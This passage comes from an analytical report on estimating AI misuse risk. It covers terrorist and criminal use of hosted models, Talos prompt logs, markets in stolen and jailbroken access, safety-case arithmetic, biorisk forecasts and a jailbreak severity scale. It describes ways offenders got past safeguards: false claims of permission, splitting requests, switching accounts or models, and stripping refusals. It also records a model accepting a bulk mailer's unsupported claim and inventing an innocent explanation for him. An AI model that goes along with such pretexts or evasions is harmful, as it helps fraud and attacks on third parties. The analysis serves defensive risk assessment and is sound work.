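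Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 because of its sustained activity, and spent the next ten days banning accounts and tracing its extent. At its busiest, the group's software made several requests a second, which no human could do. This automation made the campaign efficient but also easier to notice, and a more patient group might have avoided notice for longer. An assessor who relies on this case may therefore overestimate how well providers detect slower misuse.

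In its September 2026 collection, Anthropic reported that the same way of working had spread to every class of threat actor it investigated, helped by publicly available software that does much of what the group had built for itself. Others could now copy the method without repeating the work of finding it.

### Boko Haram's AI units

The best account of a terrorist group's use of AI comes from interviews rather than from an AI provider. Antonia Juelich, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, interviewed former members of the Nigerian jihadist group Boko Haram. In *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (2026), she writes that the interviews took place in summer 2025 and early 2026, and that the members said they had started using AI years before. HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* counts 57 interviews with 27 people from the group's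 two main factions.

Most fighters had no AI skills and generally weren't allowed to use the tools. Between 2023 and 2025, foreign jihadists trained selected commanders and provided laptops, accounts and follow-up help. One session trained 30 to 50 people. Each faction set up a specialist unit that put commanders' questions to models such as ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek and passed the answers back.

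The trainers taught jailbreaks, and members learned to ask the trainers for help when a model refused. Some requests may have worked without jailbreaks or help. One former member quoted by ADF Magazine described asking how to build a bomb and simply getting an answer. When a provider blocked an account, the unit moved to another. So the providers stopped some of the misuse, but the organisation behind it became known only when former members talked.

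Interviewees said the models had helped them identify captured equipment, repair weapons, make more powerful explosives and plan attacks. One recalled that the group had once sent 200 fighters into an attack and lost 60, and had learned with AI's help that sending 20 was sometimes better. This shows how hard it is to isolate a model's contribution, because the commanders might have learned the same lesson from losing 60 people.

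The study doesn't measure how much AI improved the group's abilities or claim that AI made otherwise impossible attacks possible. Former members may also have misremembered or exaggerated, but they come from two rival factions, so they are less likely to have made up the same story. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, quotes a newspaper report that analysts and US officials don't expect AI to transform terrorism overnight. The members' accounts and this forecast could both be right, since a group can depend on a tool every day and get only moderate gains from it.

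The most useful finding for an assessor is how the group organised itself. Many laboratory tests measure what one person can do with limited help. Boko Haram's factions had coaches, shared methods, several accounts on several services, and people whose job was to question models. A test that represents them would give a small team the same resources and roles and let it try again after each refusal.

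### What offenders typed

Prompt logs let researchers see offenders' requests without depending on a provider. Programs that connect to a hosted model often save the conversation on the computer running them, and careless offenders leave these logs where others can find them. Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this* analyses a large collection of these logs and related files.

Talos found that offenders usually just claimed to have permission, and the model complied. They commonly said that they owned the target, or were taking part in a hacking competition or a programme that pays for reports of security flaws. Some saved the claim in the model's standing instructions, so that it applied to every later session. Others divided the work into pieces that looked harmless. Talos found no sophisticated methods of disguising requests.

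In one case, a man running a bulk-mail operation asked whether it was legal to send messages to tens of millions of addresses. The model objected that the recipients hadn't signed up and called the plan close to phishing. He then claimed the recipients were former users of his website. The names of his datasets contradicted this, but the model accepted his claim without evidence and suggested an innocent explanation for the names.

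FAR.AI's minimum of $14,200 for finding a universal jailbreak on the best-defended models comes from a laboratory test in which half of the requests were plainly harmful. The offenders in the logs mostly asked for things that security professionals also ask for, so they didn't need a universal jailbreak. Many gave a false reason, which still counts as a plain request under the rule, so they used the easiest route. An assessor should therefore test hacking requests with a false claim of permission before spending money on a search for jailbreaks.

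The table shows what several of the offenders achieved. Talos judged their skill from the logs and from the quality of what they built.

| Person or group | What they wanted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Little understanding of programming | Software to flood targets with traffic | A basic version, after which the model resisted further changes |
| Experienced bulk mailer, weaker programmer | A platform for finding out which email addresses were live | A working platform with persistent faults |
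| Intermediate intruder, novice to intermediate programmer | Passwords and keys from servers with a publicly known flaw | Data from 54 targets; the target list had 9,180 |
| Junior to intermediate security tester, perhaps authorised for some of the work | Access to Brazilian websites | About 1.9 million password guesses in one attack, without a successful login |
| Operators of a toolkit with more than a dozen specialised AI agents | Break-ins that ran without supervision | A series of compromises, mostly in Southeast Asia |

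Talos concludes that an offender's existing skill largely determines how much AI helps. Novices could build things that technically worked but couldn't improve or repair them, while experts produced tools that surprised the researchers. In its September 2026 collection, Anthropic claims instead that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, an Anthropic analysis of a year of real attacks, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) also question whether technical sophistication is a good guide to the risk an attacker poses.

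Much of this disagreement probably comes from how each company chose its cases. Anthropic published its most notable cases, which favours novices who achieved something remarkable. Talos also included people who failed, so its collection is better evidence about the typical novice, while Anthropic's is better evidence of what the most successful novices can do. An assessor needs both, because a risk estimate depends on how many novices succeed and how much damage a success can cause.

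Talos's conclusion that safeguards accomplished little is harder to judge. Its cases include a model that refused to run an exploit against a live website without written authorisation, and another that repeatedly resisted improving the traffic-flooding software, though by then the offender had a basic version and seemed to control nearly 2,000 internet-connected televisions. Talos describes selected cases and doesn't count attempts, so its "most of the time" isn't a success rate. People whose first request a model refused may also have left little evidence.

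### The market in ready access

Offenders can steal access to someone else's account instead of opening their own. In cases that Anthropic links to the criminal group ShinyHunters, attackers stole victims' AI keys, the codes that let a company's software use a paid model, and used one key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Identity checks on new customers don't prevent this, because the stolen key belongs to a customer the provider already trusts. The provider has to notice that the customer's behaviour has changed.

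People also share access. DW mentions extremists who split the cost of ChatGPT subscriptions, and contacts outside Nigeria helped Boko Haram's units manage paid accounts. One Chinese-speaking operator in the Talos logs spent part of a long session trying to use hosted models through a reselling service without enough credit.

Others sell chatbots made for crime. Many of these products add little to existing models. The service described earlier, for example, resold jailbroken access to a hosted model. Channel Post MEA, summarising research by Talos, reports that many so-called AI tools on criminal markets are scams aimed at other criminals. An assessor who counts adverts will therefore overestimate the number of working products, and a count of paying customers may include people who got nothing for their money.

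Prices can still be informative. The British ransomware seller charged up to $1,200 for a single tool in 2025. A year later, researchers removed the refusals from GLM-5.3 for about the same amount, which gave them a model that could write many such tools. In *The safety penalty*, a Talos opinion piece, Bianco (2026) argues that most attackers don't even need to remove refusals, because they can pick an open-weight model that rarely refuses. One Spanish-speaking offender in the logs switched to a model without restrictions after another model refused to help find weaknesses in apps on the messaging service Telegram. The unrestricted model then copied the records of more than 1,300 users of one app.

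Free alternatives limit what sellers of illicit access can charge. If offenders still pay a lot for access to a particular hosted model, this suggests that the model is better than the free ones and that its safeguards are hard to get past. A falling price could mean that someone has found an easy jailbreak or that open-weight models have caught up. The assessor can tell which by checking whether the price fell for every hosted model or only for one.

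### The warnings of late 2026

On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported that attacks by people using AI agents had risen markedly since September. Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to other models. The NCSC considered the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not a new kind of attack, and said that good security practice would prevent nearly all of them. On 5 December, the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October.

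These warnings don't necessarily conflict with the poor results of novices in the Talos logs, because attacks can increase without more people carrying them out. If ten experienced criminals each used agents to go from 50 targets a month to 500, there would be 4,500 more attacks a month with no new offenders. The NCSC's description fits this explanation, since an agent adds speed and persistence for someone who already knows what to do. It would also fit many beginners running the same copied software.

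An assessor can tell whether a few groups or thousands of beginners are responsible by looking at how the attacks vary. If it is a few groups, the same servers, payment addresses and habits should keep appearing. If thousands of beginners have joined in, there should be more basic mistakes, more beginners asking for help on forums and more first-time offenders among those arrested. The answer affects which defence is worth funding, because arresting ten people could end a wave of attacks by a few groups but would hardly affect one by thousands of beginners.

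### Reading an incomplete record

Recorded cases over-represent careless offenders. Suppose 900 of 1,000 offenders are careless and 100 are careful, and investigators detect 20% of the careless ones but 2% of the careful ones. The record would then contain 180 careless offenders and 2 careful ones, so careful offenders would make up 10% of all offenders but about 1% of recorded ones. Careful offenders are also likely to be more skilled, so the record would make offenders look less capable than they are. This applies particularly to the Talos logs, because researchers can see only the logs that someone left exposed.

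If two independent sources record some of the same offenders, the overlap gives a rough idea of how many both missed. Suppose a provider finds 100 offenders and a security firm finds 40, of whom 10 are also on the provider's list. The provider has found a quarter of the firm's offenders, and if it has also found a quarter of all offenders, there are about 400 in total. In practice, both sources tend to catch the same careless people, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low, so the estimate is best treated as a minimum.

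Gaps in a provider's reports can also mislead. Apart from one case of illicit copying of a model's abilities, Anthropic's September 2026 collection contains no misuse of its most capable models, the Fable and Mythos classes. The company points to the safeguards on these models, which probably partly explain the absence. But the models were also newer, and any misuse of them may have been harder to detect.

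Offenders may also have gone elsewhere. Bianco says that state-sponsored groups banned by providers moved their work to models they ran themselves. The provider would then record a success while the misuse continued where it couldn't see it. In October 2024 Anthropic automatically banned two of four accounts opened by a North Korean hacking group before the group had sent any prompts, and the group abandoned the other two. The group's wider campaign still went on to compromise more than 140 victims.

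Assessors should also be careful not to attribute everything an offender did to AI. In another of the Talos cases, a Turkish-speaking operator used other people's computers to mine cryptocurrency and ran AI models throughout their own servers. None of the conversations Talos recovered connected AI directly to the mining software. The operator got in mainly through file-sharing programs whose owners had mostly kept the default password, which can be guessed without AI. The case could accurately be described as an AI user's criminal operation even if AI contributed only routine maintenance, as may have happened here.

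To avoid this mistake, an assessor can record separately whether the offender used a model, whether it helped with the harmful step, and whether the offender needed it for that step. The ransomware case probably meets all three conditions, while the Finnish stabbing meets only the first. For Boko Haram, the evidence is fairly strong on the first two and weak on the third. If investigators can't answer the third question, the assessor should leave it blank rather than assume the model was essential.

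The absence of a catastrophe is the least informative part of the record. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published by Harvard's Belfer Center, treats a major terrorist attack enabled by AI as something that has yet to happen. Suppose such an attack has been possible for three years. If the true chance was 1% a year, the probability of seeing none in that time is about 97%. If it was 5% a year, the probability is still about 86%. Three years without an attack therefore do very little to distinguish between two estimates that differ by a factor of five. Even if attacks happened once a year on average, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing none in three years.

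Three years is also a generous assumption, because the models have changed so much that an assessor can learn little from the early years about what people could do with an agent released last month. Failed and abandoned attempts are more informative than successful ones because there are more of them. If an assessor learns that several people tried to make a weapon with a model's help and all gave up when they couldn't get the materials, that is some evidence about which step is stopping people. If later attempts get past that step, the assessor can revise the estimate before anyone succeeds.

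## Combining effort and uplift into a risk estimate

Neither effort nor uplift is a risk on its own. A very helpful model adds little risk if hardly anyone can get past its safeguards, and a model that anyone can configure adds little if it barely helps. The simplest way to combine the two is to multiply four terms:

*extra harm per year = people who try × share who get a working configuration × change in their chance of success × damage per success*

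Suppose 2,000 people a year attempt a certain fraud and 40% of them manage to configure a model to help. The model raises those users' chance of success from 10% to 15%, and each success costs the victim $5,000. The model then adds 2,000 × 0.4 × 0.05 = 40 successful frauds a year, which cost victims $200,000.

| Term | What feeds it | How good the evidence is |
|---|---|---|
| People who try | Recorded misuse; how often people misused earlier technologies | Mostly a guess |
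| Share who get a working configuration | Time, money and skill needed for each route, compared with what the threat actor would spend | Measured for experts, mostly guessed for novices |
| Change in chance of success | Uplift trials | Measured on safe stand-in tasks; applying it to the real task takes judgement |
| Damage per success | Past incidents | Good for common crimes, a guess for attacks that have never happened |

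The second term depends on people's budgets as well as on the safeguards. Suppose 600 of 1,000 people would spend no more than $50, another 300 would spend up to $1,000, and the last 100 would spend more. If the cheapest working method costs $500, 400 people can use the model. If someone posts a copy that takes ten minutes to set up, all 1,000 can use it.

The second and third terms can also overlap. Unlike most uplift trials, the computer-based study of novices left the safeguards on, so multiplying its result by the share of people who get past them would count the safeguards twice.

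### Why the cheapest adequate route governs

People can switch models, so stronger safeguards on one model prevent nothing if another is easier to configure and does the task equally well. If some models help more than others, people will tend to use the most helpful one they can configure.

In an invented example, 1,000 people attempt a harmful task in one year. The success rate is 1% for those working unaided, 2% for those using a weaker open-weight model that is free to everyone, and 3% for those using a stronger hosted model.

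At first, 900 people can get past the hosted model's safeguards and the other 100 use the open model. The expected number of successes is 900 × 3% + 100 × 2% = 29, compared with 10 if nobody had AI. The provider then strengthens the safeguards so that only 100 people can get past them. The other 900 use the open model, so the expected number falls to 100 × 3% + 900 × 2% = 21. The stronger safeguards stop 800 of the 900 people who could get past the old ones, but prevent only 8 of the 19 successes that AI had added.

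The number of successes prevented is the 800 people shut out multiplied by the difference between their success rates with the two models. Only the success rate with the open model varies in the table.

| Success rate with the open model | Successes with weak hosted safeguards | Successes with strong hosted safeguards | Prevented, out of those AI added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (no help at all) | 28 | 12 | 16 of 18 |
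| 2% | 29 | 21 | 8 of 19 |
| 3% (as good as the hosted model) | 30 | 30 | 0 of 20 |

An assessor who forgot about the open model would use the first row and credit the provider with preventing twice as many successes as it did.

In the same figures, the open model adds more risk when the hosted model has strong safeguards. It raises the total from 12 to 21 in that case, compared with 28 to 29 when the safeguards are weak. An open release can therefore look harmless mainly because hosted models are easy to misuse, and that judgement becomes outdated once providers improve their safeguards.

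### From red-team hours to expected harm

Clymer and colleagues show in more detail how the effort needed to get past safeguards could reduce harm. Their hypothetical developer makes a structured argument, called a safety case, that the risk of novices using its system to cause large-scale harm stays below a stated level.

The developer has specialists write a set of harmful requests representing what a novice would need to ask. A paid red team of testers then tries to get the model to answer them. For each tester, the developer plots the number of requests answered against the hours spent getting past the safeguards. Banning the testers would interrupt their work, so the developer tells them when it would have banned them and adds the time they would have needed to get a new account. A separate team measures that time. The developer then combines the testers' results into a single curve.

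Next, specialists estimate how a novice's chance of success would grow with the time they spent if the model had no safeguards. The developer assumes that safeguards don't change what the novice asks, only how long it takes:

*chance of success with safeguards after (working time + evasion time) = chance of success without safeguards after working time alone*

Finally, specialists estimate how long novices are willing to keep trying, since some will give up before they succeed. The expected annual harm is the number of attempts per year, multiplied by the damage per success and by the average chance of success, which takes into account how long people persist.

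Suppose a novice needs 100 answers and can use five a day. After 20 days of work, they have a 10% chance of success. If getting past the safeguards for all 100 requests takes another 40 days, they reach that 10% chance only after 60 days. If half of novices would persist for 20 days but only a tenth would persist for 60, the safeguards reduce the number who reach a 10% chance of success by 80%.

One of the published formulas appears to contain an error. It calculates the risk when people have no AI assistant using the success curve for people who have the assistant without safeguards. Anyone who used this formula would conclude that a model with safeguards never adds risk.

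The developer keeps testing after release and gives itself one month to respond if the risk is heading above the limit. Clymer and colleagues checked whether a month is fast enough by simulating a universal jailbreak suddenly appearing. With their example settings, the risk took three months to pass the limit, because novices still needed time to complete their attempts. They describe the one-month period as arbitrary, and leave open what a developer should do about harms that take only a few days. The argument therefore suits a long biological project better than hacking, where an attack can be over before the developer notices the jailbreak.

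The red-team hours are the best-supported part of the calculation. The testers are more skilled than novices, can attempt the requests in any order and are paid for success, so their times should be shorter than a novice's. The weakest part is the estimate of how long people will persist, which nobody has observed. If 30% of novices in the example persisted for 60 days, rather than 10%, the safeguards would reduce the number who get that far by only 40%.

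Clymer and colleagues also assume that the number of attempts is fixed, though a more helpful model might encourage more people to try, and that novices who meet a refusal keep working on the same assistant, though many would switch to another model. An assessor can correct for switching by also estimating the chance of success with the best alternative, and using whichever chance is higher at each point in time. Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain inputs, but think it is generally more helpful than having no model.

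### What experts expect for biological risk

When nobody can measure a term, an assessor can ask people to estimate it or the final risk directly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025) reports a survey in which 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading general forecasters estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic that killed more than 100,000 people in 2028.

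| Condition | Median expert's estimate |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, but with AI safeguards and compulsory screening of orders for synthetic genetic material | 0.4% |

In the last two rows, AI adds 0.95 percentage points of risk and the countermeasures remove 0.85 of those points, or about 90%. In the worked example, stronger safeguards removed only 8 of 19 added successes, or 42%. The experts' countermeasures do better partly because they require the most advanced models to be closed, so nobody can switch to an open one. They also include screening of orders, which blocks offenders whichever model they use. The 0.4% is therefore poor evidence of what jailbreak protection would achieve by itself, especially now that strong open-weight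 models are public.

Most of the forecasters thought AI wouldn't match the virologists until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025. If the experts' answers were reliable, their general estimate should then have risen from 0.3% towards 1.5%. Yet when the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 77 people about Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial some months later, the median was still 0.3%. The comparison is loose, because a different group answered a slightly different question, but it suggests that people are poor at predicting how worried they would be in some future situation.

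In the second survey, a quarter of respondents put the risk at 0.005% or lower and another quarter at 1% or higher, a 200-fold difference. These estimates include accidental releases from laboratories, so some of the estimated risk does not come from misuse.

Expertise in the subject didn't help people predict the trial's result. The median virologist expected 30% of novices to finish the core tasks without AI and 40% with it, but the actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%. Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, came closer with 8% and 16%. Of the 65 people who answered again after learning the result, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of an outbreak, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median estimate fell to 0.2%.

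*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) estimates the risk of an attack in which a lone offender or very small group causes an epidemic. The estimate has six terms: the number of people, their ability, their chance of being stopped, their willingness to try, the chance that an outbreak spreads, and the deaths it would cause. Righetti compared today's risk with the risk if AI enabled another 10% of science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza and also helped them plan an attack.

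| Annual chance of such an epidemic | Today | With the future AI, before countermeasures |
|---|---|---|
| Righetti's estimate (90% range) | 0.15% (0.02% to 1.4%) | 1.0% (0.15% to 13%) |
| Median of 11 reviewers (90% range) | 0.1% (0.01% to 1%) | 0.6% (0.1% to 3.3%) |

Righetti estimates that expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year, with a range of 1,200 to 305,000 for the 14,000 figure. The reviewers' agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because they read a draft of Righetti's reasoning before giving their own numbers.

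Righetti also found that expected deaths rose much more when both ability and willingness increased than when only one did. For example, if a model tripled people's chance of success and news of this doubled the number who tried, there would be six times as many successes, but an uplift trial could measure only the increase in people's chance of success.

The ranges come from a simulation that picks a plausible value for each term, multiplies the values, and repeats this many thousands of times. This gives narrower ranges than assuming the worst for every term at once. If each of four terms could be wrong by a factor of 3 in either direction, multiplying the worst cases gives a factor of 81. If the errors are independent, the simulated result is usually within a factor of about 9, because some terms will be too high while others are too low.

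### A model of cyber risk

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025) models nine types of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. For each type, it multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from a success. AI can affect all four factors, and modest changes compound. If AI raised each factor by 25%, the expected damage would be 2.4 times as high.

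The researchers first estimated the damage attackers would do with little or no use of AI. They then asked how each number in that estimate would change if attackers had a model that could solve particular tasks from two public hacking tests. This links a test score to an amount of harm, so an assessor can update the estimate when a better model comes out.

Asking experts is slow. The researchers approached 43 experts, and nine agreed to take part. They covered only one type of attack, ransomware against small and medium-sized firms. For the other eight types, the researchers had a language model play five different experts.

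In the ransomware case, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The human experts' estimates therefore implied a much larger increase in total risk, in places more than ten times as large. The human experts also disagreed much more about quantities than about probabilities. One gave a figure for AI-assisted attackers that was a third of the figure for attackers without AI, perhaps because they overlooked the no-AI figure.

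With AI as it was in October 2025, the expected damage rose in seven of the nine cases and fell for state espionage and for ransomware against large firms. The simulated experts thought that clumsy AI tools might hinder skilled attackers. But they also tended to give narrower ranges than the original estimates, which lowered the averages, so at least part of the fall probably comes from the method. The estimated risk was significantly higher still with an AI that could do every task in the two tests. Neither weak nor strong attackers consistently gained more from AI in the models.

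The calculation doesn't include defenders' responses, and it assumes that every attacker has unrestricted access to the AI. Murray and colleagues suggest adding a term for the chance that an attacker gets this access. An assessor should apply it only to the damage that AI adds. Suppose attacks cost $100 million a year without AI and would cost $150 million if every attacker had it. If 40% of attackers get access, the estimate is $120 million. Multiplying the whole $150 million by 40% would give $60 million, which leaves out the damage that attackers without AI would still cause.

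Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. Their results are more useful for showing which terms matter in each case and where experts disagree.

### How long the advantage lasts

A risk estimate applies to a particular date, because the models available to everyone keep improving. Policy researcher Helen Toner points out in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that the best models cost more and more to train, while the cost of reaching any fixed level of ability falls quickly. Misuse usually depends on a fixed level. A model good enough to help a novice attack a power grid remains so after better models come out, and models with that ability get cheaper.

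Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports an August 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a home graphics card trail the best models by a year or less. Larger open models trail by less. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) compares how far models get in an attack on a simulated company network. The open-weight GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a hosted model released less than seven months earlier. A full-length run cost about $46 with GLM-5.2, compared with $85 with Claude Opus 4.5.

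*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 3 December 2026) gives the latest general estimate of the lag, measured as the time open-weight models took to reach scores closed models had already achieved. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177. In May, Epoch AI had put the average lag since January at four months.

The lag seems to be longer for hacking. In July, the UK AI Security Institute put it at 4–7 months, down from 6–10 months through most of 2025. In October, Barry put it at 6–7 months after comparing the newer GLM-5.3 with earlier closed models (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). The two estimates use different tests, so they don't show that the lag grew over the summer.

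A lag in months also doesn't measure how much more capable the best closed models are. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for hacking when it came out, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

The lag between a hosted model's release and that of an equally good open model limits how many successes the hosted model's safeguards can prevent. In the worked example, strong safeguards prevented 8 successes a year. If the lag is six months and attempts are spread evenly over the year, the safeguards prevent 4 successes in the first half of the year and none in the second. With a three-month lag, they prevent 2.

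But defenders can use that time. Toner calls the gap between the first models with a dangerous ability and the spread of that ability an "adaptation buffer", a limited period in which people know what offenders will soon be able to do and can prepare. They could fix weak computer systems, screen orders for genetic material, or stockpile protective equipment. If defenders in the worked example halved everyone's chance of success by the middle of the year, the second half would bring 7.5 successes instead of 15, a reduction nearly twice as large as the one from the safeguards.

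Toner suggests that developers can lengthen the buffer by delaying the wide release of a new ability, and that researchers can lengthen it by predicting dangerous abilities earlier, so that preparation starts sooner. An article in Lawfare similarly argues for giving defenders early access to models that are good at finding security flaws. It explains that the time runs out quickly because AI has so far sped up the discovery of flaws much more than the writing of fixes, which developers and system administrators must test before installing.

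A finished security fix doesn't protect users until they have it. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before the updates reached users. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

Whether the buffer is long enough depends on the harm. A software company can fix a known flaw within weeks, but a new law on screening genetic orders could easily take longer than the lag between closed and open models. Toner also warns that a new technique could suddenly make models that are already public much more dangerous, which would leave no buffer.

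### Are such numbers worth having?

Many people distrust these estimates, with good reason, because a figure like "0.15% a year" looks like a measurement even when most of the terms behind it are guesses. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin et al., 2024) argues that saying confidently whether AI increases biological risk requires both a sound account of how the harm would happen and a robust way to test it. A formula can set out such an account, but it doesn't provide a way to test it.

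The number of people who would try is especially uncertain, because would-be attackers don't disclose their intentions. Righetti notes that two analysts of nuclear terrorism reached vastly different conclusions from similar models.

A further problem is that the estimated average death toll depends heavily on events that almost never happen. No terrorist attack has yet caused a deadly epidemic, so Righetti estimated the toll mainly from natural epidemics. Most of the sources implied an average of between 1 million and 4.5 million deaths, but leaving out epidemics that kill more than 100 million people reduced this to between 0.4 million and 1.1 million.

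The usual reply is that a decision about safeguards implies a dollar value for the damage anyway. Suppose the hosted provider in the worked example could strengthen its safeguards for $4 million a year and prevent 8 successes. If it decides this isn't worth the money, it is acting as if each success did less than $500,000 of damage. Writing the figure down lets other people challenge it. Murray and colleagues similarly argue that experts can find exactly where they disagree only if somebody publishes specific numbers.

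I see no flaw in that reply, but it only justifies making an estimate, not trusting the result.

The estimate is most useful for questions whose answers don't depend on its least reliable guesses. In the worked example, the stronger safeguards prevent 8 of every 19 added successes whether 1,000 people try or 50,000, provided the safeguards don't change how many try. An assessor can therefore compare two safeguards without knowing how many people will try.

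To decide whether a safeguard is worth its cost, the assessor does need to know how many people try each year, but often only roughly. If each success does $1 million of damage, the $4 million safeguards pay for themselves once 500 people a year try, so the decision is the same whether the true number is 1,000 or 10,000. If it could plausibly be 100, the assessor should say so and try to narrow it down before refining the other estimates.

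## Rating a finding and deciding what to do about it

An assessor can spend months on a risk estimate, but a company or government may have only hours to decide how to respond to a newly reported jailbreak. It needs a quick way to rate how serious the finding is. In June 2026 the industry had no agreed way to do this, and a dispute over one jailbreak left all users of a leading model without access for 19 days.

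### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to trusted organisations for defensive security work.

Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called US officials two days after the release to say it had jailbroken the model. At least five other companies called. According to a source at Anthropic, the government called at 1 p.m. the next day and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. That evening the government placed them under export controls, which barred foreign nationals from using them even inside the United States. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company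 couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

Amazon's researchers found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify several software flaws. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Several weaker ones, including GPT-5.5, found the same flaws, and every model it tried could write the same demonstration code, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic also showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, a security expert. She told Axios that the researchers had asked questions any defender would ask, and that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report.

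IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in calls with officials that Amazon had found a narrow bypass, not a full jailbreak. But a source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic should have fixed the problem or paused access instead of dismissing it as isolated. Anthropic may have had time to do so, since ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"* says Amazon reportedly took its findings to the company first.

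Anthropic rated the help this particular jailbreak gave, while officials seem to have rated what the model could do without its safeguards. One official said that other models weren't national security threats because they didn't surpass the bar Mythos had set. The officials' approach would make sense if a small weakness in the safeguards were good evidence of a large one. But when the controls ended, nobody had reported a universal jailbreak for Fable 5. Anthropic also says that CAISI, part of the department that imposed the controls, tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. Officials may have known more than they disclosed, but the public evidence doesn't justify a worldwide withdrawal.

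Four weeks after the withdrawal, Kahn (2026), in *U.K. agency finds 'universal jailbreaks'*, reported that a British agency had got past the hacking safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 with jailbreaks that appeared at least as severe as the one in Fable 5. FAR.AI had tested 1,500 candidates that same month without finding a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol, so the British result also shows that a clean score on one test guarantees little.

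### Four scores and five levels

Soon after restoring Fable 5, Anthropic published a draft scale called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale rates a jailbreak on four axes.

| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Existing tools do as well | Expert-level results, or a large speed-up for experts, with severe consequences |
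| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or types of attack it works on | A single software flaw | Many different kinds |
| Ease of weaponization | The effort and skill needed to turn a known method into an attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can get hold of the method | Months of specialist work, or a trusted finder keeps it secret | Already public |

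Capability gain is another name for uplift, and the last two axes cover effort. The scale also separates two kinds of skill that an assessor needs to keep apart. Capability gain depends on an attacker's hacking expertise, while ease of weaponization depends on their skill with AI models. If a jailbroken model gives many wrong answers and only an expert can pick out the right ones, the capability gain is lower.

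The assessor adds up the four scores and converts the total to one of five levels: informational (CJS-0), low, medium, high or critical (CJS-4). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. The assessor can then raise the level but not lower it. Anthropic gives three examples of reasons to raise it: nobody can fix the jailbreak soon, it becomes much worse when combined with another finding, or it has already produced something very dangerous, such as a previously unknown critical flaw in widely used software.

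If capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the finding is rated informational. Without this rule, a jailbreak that adds no risk could get a high rating. Suppose each of the four axes runs from 0 to 4. A jailbreak that is public, works the first time and covers every type of attack would score 12 out of 16, even if it gave users only what a free scanner already gives them.

Effort and uplift multiply in a risk estimate, but their scores can be added if each point stands for a fixed multiple of harm. If every point tripled the expected harm, a jailbreak with two more points would be nine times as serious, whichever axes the points came from. The rule about zero is consistent with this, because multiplying by zero capability gain gives zero added harm. Adding the scores also assumes that a point of discoverability matters as much as a point of capability gain, which nobody has measured.

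The scale also undervalues help for beginners. The top score for capability gain requires help that is useful to experts, so a jailbreak scores lower on that axis if it only lets thousands of novices do what experts already can. But it could do more damage than one that speeds up a few experts, as attack-for-hire websites did by selling a simple attack to people with no skill.

According to Anthropic, the jailbreak in the June finding produced no capability gain, so it would rate as informational. The company wrote the scale after the dispute and had an obvious interest in that result. But the rule follows from the ordinary meaning of uplift, and an outsider can check the rating by giving the same tasks to the weaker models.

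### The Log4Shell example

Anthropic illustrates the rule with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. In two of its hypothetical cases, someone jailbreaks a model at that time and gets it to find the flaw. No other tool could have found it then, so the jailbreak would have been severe. In the third case, someone jailbreaks a present-day model and gets it to find the same flaw. Every scanner now detects it, so the capability gain is zero and the finding is rated informational.

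The example is right about Log4Shell, partly because the scanners that reduced the attacker's gain also help defenders find the flaw and install the fix. The attacker's gain can also fall to zero because a second AI company has released an equally dangerous model. That release gives attackers another source of help without repairing anyone's software, but the scale would lower the rating in the same way.

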